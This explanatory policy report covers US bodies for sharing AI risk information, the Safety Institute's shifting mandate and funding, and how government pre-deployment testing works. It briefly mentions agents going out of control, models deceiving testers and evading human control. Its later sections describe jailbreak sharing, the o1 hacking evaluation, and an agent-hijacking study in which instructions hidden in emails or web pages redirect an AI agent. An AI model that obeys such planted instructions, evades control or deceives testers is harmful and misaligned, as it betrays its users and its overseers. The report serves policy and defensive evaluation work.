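In July 2025 the Trump administration took up the idea in *America's AI Action Plan*, its national AI strategy. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security to lead the AI-ISAC, in collaboration with the institute, by then called CAISI, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, and its purpose was "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure.

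More than six months later, the center was still only a plan. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters on 3 February 2026 that it was "a pre-decisional memo right now" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still weighing several options and how to balance government and industry leadership.

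The AI-ISAC apparently had not opened by early December. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed the new federal, state and private ways to share flaws found by AI, but did not include the AI-ISAC.

One reason for the delay is that other organizations already do part of the job. Andersen said the government did not want to build something too similar to what private companies had, and also did not want the industry to feel it needed a separate group later. IT-ISAC, the technology sector's ISAC, had proposed a simpler approach in its response to the Action Plan, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. An established ISAC has an obvious interest in that approach, but the approach is reasonable for ordinary threats. A hospital that receives a convincing AI-written phishing email needs the same kind of alert as for any other phishing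 email, and Health-ISAC can send it.

The balance between government and industry is harder to settle. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, described the planned body as government-led but dependent on voluntary sharing. Companies could distrust such a body as they distrust an agency, and it would have no power to make them report. Its scope would also be narrower than in the senators' idea of a body to monitor AI risks in general, because the Action Plan assigned it security threats. A developer worried that its model could help design a pathogen might find that nobody there was responsible for biology.

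### A coordinator inside government

The designers of the 2024 coordinated-disclosure scheme preferred a government office to an AI-focused ISAC. ISACs are usually in the private sector, and the designers thought that warnings with national security implications needed stronger protection. They also worried that a team receiving reports on every kind of AI risk would be slow to find the few about extreme dangers.

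A single office would also make clear whom to call. Each company would maintain one relationship and fill in one form, which officials could improve as reports arrived. The designers pointed out that the government already runs such offices. The National Response Center takes reports of oil and chemical spills, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) takes reports of suspicious payments from banks.

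They were less sure where to put the office. The Bureau of Industry and Security had experience receiving reports about AI models. CISA already passed cyber warnings between agencies and companies, and its parent department also dealt with terrorism, disasters and attacks with unconventional weapons. The Department of Energy could offer classified test facilities at its national laboratories. The US AI Safety Institute had the AI expertise, and companies might have less to fear from it because its parent, NIST, is not a regulator.

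Even on that argument for the institute, the main objection to a government coordinator holds, which is that companies will tell an agency less. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, made this objection in May 2026 in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief distinguishes sharing, a continuing exchange that depends on trust, from incident reporting, a one-way and usually compulsory notice to an authority. The Forum argued that companies will rationally hold back if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, so it wanted near misses and early warning signs to go through voluntary channels.

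The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to file the reports. Their behaviour supports only part of it. Anthropic told the government about Mythos though it had no duty to, and other developers talk to the institute voluntarily. But reporting that a model is extraordinarily capable also advertises the company that built it, while reporting that a thief has copied the model's weights or that its safeguards failed for a month brings the company no prestige. The objection is weak for test results but strong for thefts and accidents, where a delay of a few hours matters most.

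As a partial remedy, the designers suggested agreements like those Homeland Security already uses, in which a company promises complete information and the agency promises to use it only for stated purposes. A host with no power to punish would also help, but the institute fits that description less well than it seems to, because its parent department, Commerce, also runs export controls. A company's lawyers may not care much which part of the department received the report.

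The designers suggested that if the government did not create the office, a body outside government could serve instead, like the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long coordinated the disclosure of software flaws. A non-governmental coordinator could start without a law or an executive order, and could hire faster if its staff did not need security clearances. But staff without clearances could not compare a company's report with secret intelligence, which is one of the main reasons for having a coordinator close to government.

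#### Would a new office be needed?

Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, made a different case against new institutions when he testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said that many developers already had voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI, and that improving those would be faster than building new ones because the people involved already trusted each other.

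As evidence, he argued that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. By early 2026 the leading models scored around 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%. Models had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024. Anyone following these results could have expected a model that was very good at hacking, though they could not have predicted the exact month.

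Yet Meserole also said that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low. By then the Forum had existed for nearly three years, with a mandate to share information with governments as well as companies. If officials still did not know, either too little information went through the existing channels or the people in government who received it did not pass it on. More trust between a developer and its contact at the institute would not solve the second problem, because someone in government must have the job of telling the other agencies.

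### The Treasury's clearinghouse

In section 2(d) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. The Commerce Department, and with it the institute, was not on that list. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's summary, the clearinghouse has to:

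- coordinate the search for software flaws, so that five teams don't scan one program while nobody scans another;
- find flaws and confirm that they are real;
- decide which repairs are most urgent, and coordinate both the repairs and the distribution of patches.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. By then it was already taking in and ranking flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, officials had not explained who would run it from day to day, how they would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

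Some details of Gold Eagle were clearer by September. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks that they are real and removes duplicates. It then discloses the flaws to software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used for this purpose. Researchers who find flaws by traditional methods still report them directly to VINCE, and companies under attack still use the normal incident-reporting channels. Gold Eagle thus mostly screens reports for an older system, which was a sensible design for something built in six weeks.

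#### Trust and secrecy

In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. Hosting Gold Eagle at the Treasury probably makes banks more wary, because one of the Treasury's own bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. A separation like the one between NERC's two staffs might reduce this fear, but the Treasury would have to promise it clearly.

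Gold Eagle must also protect the information it collects, including unrepaired flaws in widely used software and a ranking of the most serious, which would be extremely useful to a hostile intelligence service. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN, which is also part of the Treasury and was one of the 2024 designers' precedents, took some systems offline after a cyber incident and extended firms' reporting deadlines. FinCEN was still investigating at the time, and there is no evidence that the incident affected Gold Eagle. But the designers had preferred government partly for its security, and an incident at a government office that collects sensitive reports makes that advantage less certain.

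Gold Eagle has much better access to intelligence. The NSA's involvement should let Gold Eagle prioritize flaws that foreign hackers are already using, which no company could do alone. A drawback is that the NSA may want to keep some flaws open for its own spying.

#### Finding more than anyone can fix

Gold Eagle's hardest test is getting flaws repaired. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

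The true share is probably higher because, as with Anthropic's figures from May, some repairs are not announced. The ledger also covers Anthropic's own findings, so it cannot measure how well Gold Eagle works, but it shows that repairs were still far behind reports six months later.

Sorting the reports helps with part of this problem. Suppose a volunteer who can repair ten flaws a month receives a hundred reports, of which thirty are duplicates and twenty are wrong. A good clearinghouse would remove those fifty and put the ten most dangerous flaws at the top. The volunteer would then spend the month on those ten, but wouldn't repair any more flaws than before.

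To raise that number, Gold Eagle would have to supply tested patches with its reports or pay people to write patches. Its formal tasks include coordinating repairs and distributing patches, so its design doesn't rule this out. But the White House described it as using the "existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests it will get little new money and no new power over software makers. CISA has ordered civilian federal agencies to first repair the flaws that attackers can most easily exploit, but it generally cannot order a private company to do so, let alone a volunteer in another country.

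Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* took a similar view. They thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Andersen, who was CISA's acting director by August, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference that month. That is sound advice when only some flaws can be fixed quickly, but it means accepting that many real flaws will stay open for a long time.

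The number of finders is still growing. The Linux Foundation is working with companies to secure open-source software with AI, and California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August. Each new programme makes Gold Eagle's duplicate checks more valuable, but only if the people running the programme choose to send their findings to Gold Eagle.

### The companies' forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit body that the industry supports. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about AI risks, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides into three categories:

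- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent;
- threats to models, including who is trying to steal or manipulate them and how;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The members also limited what they may do with the information. A company that learns of a rival's jailbreak can use it to test its own models, improve its safeguards, detect attackers or do safety research, but not to build a more attractive product. This restriction makes it easier to send competitors a working attack, though a company could find it hard to prove that a rival had broken the rule.

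In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the exchange to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods, and that these had helped firms make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts whose answers could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The Forum did not say how many items members had shared or give examples of what a member changed as a result, so an outsider cannot tell whether the companies exchange warnings daily or a few times a year. Members may also share only what is easy to share. The Forum lists jailbreak collections among its successes but mentions no case of a member warning the others about a dangerous new ability.

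The Forum also produces useful shared terminology. The 2024 scheme listed it as a possible substitute for NIST in settling common terms for dangerous abilities. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which the Forum published in late 2026, covers one part of that work with a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking ability. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December.

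#### What the government sees

The government receives no information automatically under the agreement. In its May 2026 brief, more than a year after the companies signed, the Forum said it was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Officials can read what the Forum publishes and learn more from individual developers that choose to tell them. Five competitors could therefore hear about a dangerous ability before any official does.

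Telling other developers before the government makes sense for jailbreaks, because developers can check and repair their own models faster than an agency could. But if a model gains the ability to design pathogens, the government should hear first. Other developers cannot improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare hospitals, and each extra company that hears the news could leak it.

The Forum's small membership makes secrets easier to keep, but it does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to start sharing information with other frontier companies. Each new member brings information that the others lack, but also adds people who could misuse what they receive.

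Some members may be moving further from government oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a safety standards body without such oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A private body can write good technical standards, but it cannot tell a hospital system to prepare for an attack, so it would not replace a channel to the agencies that can.

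### Dividing the work

None of these bodies should receive every warning, because who can act on a warning depends on what it is about. A jailbreak that may work on several companies' models should go first to the Forum. A flaw in a web browser should go to Gold Eagle, and the existing ISACs can tell hospitals and water companies which repairs to install. A dangerous new ability should go to a government coordinator, since only the government can compare it with secret intelligence and bring in the agencies that would have to prepare.

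Dividing the work creates handovers, and a warning can get lost in any of them. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that makes its model much better at attacking power grids. The Forum needs to know because rivals' models may have the same flaw, and the government needs to know because the grid is exposed whether or not the developer fixes its model. Under the present arrangements, the developer would have to recognize that both need to know and report to each separately.

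The Forum's members could fix part of the problem without a new law by agreeing that anyone who shares a capability of concern through the Forum also tells a named federal office on the same day. The institute is the most plausible recipient for now, because many developers already talk to it and its staff can judge the tests. It would need its own standing arrangements to pass warnings about biological dangers to the Department of Health and Human Services and warnings about hacking to CISA. Until the companies and the government agree on something like this, a developer that finds its model can help design a pathogen has a written procedure for telling five competitors, but what it tells officials depends on its separate arrangements with them.

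## What is the US AI Safety Institute, and what is it allowed to do?

The US AI Safety Institute is a small technical office inside NIST. Its staff test AI models, advise the companies that make them, write voluntary guidelines, and bring federal agencies together. It has had three names in three years. Congress has never passed a law setting out its duties, so they depend largely on what the current Commerce Secretary wants.

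### The founding mandate

The Biden administration announced the institute in early November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit in Britain and a few days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted it to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for testing and securing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and address known harms.

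Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a fuller plan in May 2024, which her department summarised in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The plan put science first because there were no standard measures for frontier models and the methods for testing them were immature. The institute intended to test advanced models itself, write guidance on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and build a network with similar institutes abroad. The institute had recently opened an office in the San Francisco area, partly to recruit people. By autumn 2024, the department had also gathered about 280 members into a consortium on AI safety.

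### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the institute existed to support, in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, so his complaint described what he disliked in Biden's policy more accurately than it described the institute.

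The mandate itself changed a good deal.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main contact for testing and joint research |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and known harms | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not among the announced tasks | Assess what adversaries' models can do, who is adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways in) |
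| Other governments | Align its work with institutes in allied countries | Guard against foreign rules that burden American technology, and ensure US dominance of international standards |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not among the announced tasks |
| Outside partners | Universities, industry and civil society | AI developers and evaluators |

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Both had a point. The institute kept its voluntary agreements with developers and went on testing their models, which matters most for a channel. But Lutnick gave it new reasons for doing so,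 and added work on foreign models that would take up the time of the same few people.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow the channel or make little difference, depending on how officials read it. A test in which a model writes a working cyberattack demonstrates a risk, but a researcher's suspicion that a half-trained model is learning to deceive its testers does not, even though an early-warning system should collect such suspicions. Lutnick's examples also left out a model's ability to evade human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's order. He introduced the examples with "such as", so the institute could still study that danger, although it was not instructed to.

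### The second renaming

The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The change followed an executive order that told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order uses the term as a new name for AI, including ordinary chatbots. NIST's long-standing page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026.

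This time almost nothing else changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that Lutnick named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in work on standards, while the new text refers to NIST staff in general.

The examples of demonstrable risk also stayed the same, which is harder to defend than it was in 2025. By November 2026, public anxiety was growing over reports of out-of-control AI agents, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Such agents have already caused incidents, so they surely count as a demonstrable risk.

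### What "primary point of contact" means

Both the 2025 and 2026 mandates describe the institute as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and collaborative research on commercial systems. A company that wants officials to examine a new model can therefore go straight to the institute. Its staff can agree the terms, run the tests and find specialists elsewhere in the government, such as Energy Department experts on nuclear materials, so the company doesn't have to find them itself. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, says leading companies come voluntarily for help evaluating their most capable models before release.

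But a Commerce Secretary can choose a contact only for his own department and cannot make the NSA, the Treasury or the White House use it. Trump, for example, did not require the Treasury to consult Commerce about its clearinghouse.

The institute's role is also limited to testing and research. None of its six tasks is to receive emergency reports, such as that someone has stolen a model or that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network. A company could still phone its usual contact at the institute, who could pass the message on, but this would depend on goodwill and on the contact knowing whom to tell. It is also unclear whether a model that a company uses only for its own research counts as a "commercial" system.

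### Why companies like a standards agency, and what it costs

NIST does not license products or fine people. Its standards are usually voluntary, and companies follow its guidance because they find it useful or because their customers expect them to. A developer can therefore discuss a weakness in its model with the institute's engineers, who cannot punish it for having one.

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers. They argued that this had spared the institutes political fights and much of the bureaucracy that comes with deciding other people's rights, and had left them small, technical and quick. It also helped with recruitment. The American institute, for example, hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback.

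The institute cannot demand a document, enter a company's offices or delay a release. If its testers found that a model about to be released could help a novice make a nerve agent, they could tell the company and warn other agencies. The company would then decide whether to release the model as planned, unless another part of the government had a legal way to stop it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, as the Associated Press pointed out. It doesn't need a manufacturer's permission because it can buy a car. The institute can likewise test models whose weights are public without the developer's permission, and its staff completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the model's release in June 2026. An unreleased American model exists only on computers that the developer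 controls, so the institute has less freedom to test such models than published foreign ones, even though advance warning would be most valuable for the unreleased models.

The institute has had some informal leverage. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stricter rules later. That threat presumably weakened when Lutnick publicly opposed regulation. The researchers also reported a concern that closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality, which is reasonable for any tester that depends on companies for future access.

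The institute is also not fully separate from regulators. Lutnick said in his 2025 statement that CAISI would regularly coordinate with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security. This gives the institute access to officials with legal powers, but it will not reassure a cautious company.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute's engineers can get a model to answer questions about enriching uranium, but they may be unable to tell whether the answers are right or how much they would help someone build a weapon. The experts who can judge the answers work at the national laboratories, and some of what they know is classified. The institute leads only unclassified evaluations.

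In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the two kinds of knowledge together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the institute as chair and lists these first members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
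- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

They agreed to develop new tests together, assess risks to national security and carry out joint red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This list is broader than the three examples in the institute's own mandate, so the system covers a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons even though Lutnick did not mention it.

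The taskforce survived the change of president and the first renaming. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

Its initial membership also closely resembles that of the working groups in the 2024 coordinated-disclosure scheme, so the officials who would need to hear a warning have already worked together. But the taskforce's announced job ends with judging how dangerous a model is. Nobody has publicly asked it to decide who warns hospitals or power companies, and how soon. Adding that job would probably be easier than creating a new body, since the hard part of any interagency group is getting the agencies to join.

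### Ten million dollars

The institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Araujo and colleagues reported the same amount for 2024–25, and Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026.

CAISI's workload grew in July 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, including research on AI security, tests for national security, analysis of foreign competition and voluntary standards. Split evenly, $10 million a year would give each task less than $600,000, which might pay for two or three well-qualified people. NIST's list of example projects at the end of 2025 ranged from attacks on AI agents to political bias in foreign models and the effect of AI on workers' productivity. All of these are worth studying, but an office this small can't study them all well.

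Running a channel would cost extra. The proposal for coordinated disclosure budgets $8 million a year for its coordinator, equal to four-fifths of the institute's budget.

There is little public data on the size of its staff. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff members in October 2024. In December 2025, CAISI had offices in San Francisco and Washington and was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in hacking and biology, some of whom could join as guest researchers. By November 2026, the Associated Press was describing CAISI as a "tiny" division that had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

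### Bills to put the institute into law

The US AI Safety Institute was established at President Biden's direction, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which introduced Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. Congress has since funded the institute without defining its purpose in law. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could therefore rewrite its mandate in a press release, and a later secretary could presumably close it the same way.

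Members of both parties have tried to change this since 2024. That September, the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish such a center, and House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its supporters. Companies have reason to support a permanent office that tests them, because an office without powers would constrain them much less than a regulator. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that a Senate committee passed a similar bill by voice vote that year. Neither bill became law.

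Four more proposals followed in 2026. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Senate bill in February. This version would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and create test facilities with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April, would also establish the center within NIST, according to BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The other two came from the House in June and differ in how much work they would give the institute.

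#### A legal basis without legal powers

The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. As introduced, it would add several things that a channel needs. It would require the institute to support information sharing between companies and federal agencies to reduce risks, and let it run classified as well as unclassified evaluations. The institute's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The bill would also keep what companies share confidential.

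The bill from Obernolte and his co-sponsors would not let the institute compel anyone. It keeps testing voluntary and explicitly gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The law would expire after five years.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. One of the amendments listed there would direct the institute to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. That would bring the institute's work closer to the concerns about control that Lutnick's examples left out. The committee also approved another bill, which would direct NIST to consult CISA and set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws and failures in AI systems, with a national database.

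The institute's funding was unsettled. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. By the Associated Press's comparison, $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget, and $100 million would slightly exceed it.

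He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 experts whom the institute could hire outside normal civil-service rules and pay as much as the vice president. This limit may matter as much as the money, because frontier developers compete for the same people and standard government pay does little to attract them.

#### Power over the auditors

Three weeks earlier, on 4 June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had released a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would put CAISI into law with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and this makes it harder to pass than a bill about one office.

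Under this draft, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their risk management plans and reports on their models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they would also have to hire independent auditors, certified by CAISI, to check their compliance. CAISI would still have no inspectors of its own, but a company could no longer avoid all outside scrutiny by declining an invitation.

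The sponsors released the draft to collect comments before introducing a formal bill. H.R. 9363 was ready for the full House after the committee's vote, but the House apparently had not voted on it by early December. Until Congress passes one of these bills, the Commerce Secretary can reorganise the institute at will.

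## How does government testing of AI models work, and what has it found?

The institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer hands it over, so every such test depends on an agreement. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks with the company and suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding, so a company could presumably withdraw without penalty.

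On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

This announcement gives more detail about access than the one from 2024. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because an ordinary model may refuse to help with an attack, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped.

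The agreements also support testing in classified settings. CAISI's own mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so another agency would presumably lead that work.

NIST did not say in either announcement how long before release a company must provide a model, whether the agreements cover models that a company uses only internally, or whether the institute may publish its findings without the company's consent.

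NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the May announcement, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. CAISI has published detailed results for only a handful of models, most of them Chinese models that anyone can download. Its reports therefore explain its methods well but reveal little about what officials know of unreleased American models.

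### One evaluation, step by step

The institute and its British counterpart, then known as US AISI and UK AISI, published their first joint results on 19 November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had gone on sale four weeks before the results were published. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quoted them as calling their work "separate but complementary tests".

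Their second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, is a good example of how an evaluation works. Both models are now long out of date, but the institute still follows most of the same steps, which the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes in detail.

The testers first chose to look for risks in biology, hacking, and the development of software and AI. Within hacking, they concentrated on automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and left out other skills, such as tricking people into giving up their passwords. These choices limit what the tests can find, because a test of one skill cannot reveal a danger in another.

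For its hacking tasks, the American team used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional competitions. In each challenge, the competitor has to break into a deliberately flawed program or decode a file to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. A computer can check the flag, so nobody has to judge the attack. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately by its own experts and outside specialists. A model is less likely to have learned the answers to private tasks from its training data.

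A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers had to give it tools. They built a program that sent o1 a description of the task and a list of tools, which included a command line, the programming language Python, a file editor and software for reverse-engineering other programs. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This loop continued until the model submitted the flag or had sent 100 messages.

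The testers tried this set-up on practice tasks before the full test and found that o1 often made formatting errors when it called a tool. They adjusted their instructions and added simple ways to recover from errors. Without these changes, they would have measured the model's difficulty using their software more than its skill at hacking.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the testers had two. Each Cybench challenge comes with the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The testers also gave the same challenges to four models that were already public. The comparison with public models is more useful for deciding whether to raise an alarm, because a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

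The American team gave each model ten attempts at every challenge. o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, or 45%, while the best older model solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more in cryptography. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the NSA and CISA also read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were and where each model was strong or weak.

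With only 40 tasks, the standard error on o1's score was eight percentage points, so its lead over the older models was suggestive at best. In the British tests, o1 did slightly worse than the best older model, solving 36% of the challenges suited to someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, compared with 46%. There were only 13 such challenges, so the gap was little more than one challenge.

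Overall, o1 performed largely on a par with models already on sale, apart from its extra ability in cryptography, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. When the American team asked o1 to improve small machine-learning systems, it achieved 48% of the best improvement by humans, compared with 49% for the best older model. It answered biology questions about as well as the older models, and better when it had specialised software for analysing DNA and proteins.

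As the last step, the two institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and published them on 18 December. The decision to release the model stayed with OpenAI, and the institutes stated that nobody should read their results as a judgment on whether it was safe to release.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A model may fail a task once and succeed the next time, because its answers are partly random. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to an imaginary test with four tasks.

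| Task | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | 10% | 65% | 93% |
| Beyond the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 40% | 66% | 73% |

The model is the same in all three columns, but its score could be reported as 40% or 73%. Most of the increase from 40% to 73% comes from the hard task, which the model can complete but rarely does.

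The increase was smaller for o1, whose score on Cybench rose from 34.5% with one attempt to 45% with ten. More attempts helped less because o1 never solved 22 of the 40 challenges and solved most of the other 18 every time.

Repeating the attack made more difference in a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent follows them while working for someone else. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments on an agent that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

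Which figure is more realistic depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Someone searching for a software flaw on their own computer can try a thousand times and needs only one success, but someone who sends a malicious email to a company's AI assistant may get only a few tries before a person notices. The o1 testers spent much less on each task than hiring a human to do it would have cost, so a patient attacker with a bigger budget might have got better results from the model.

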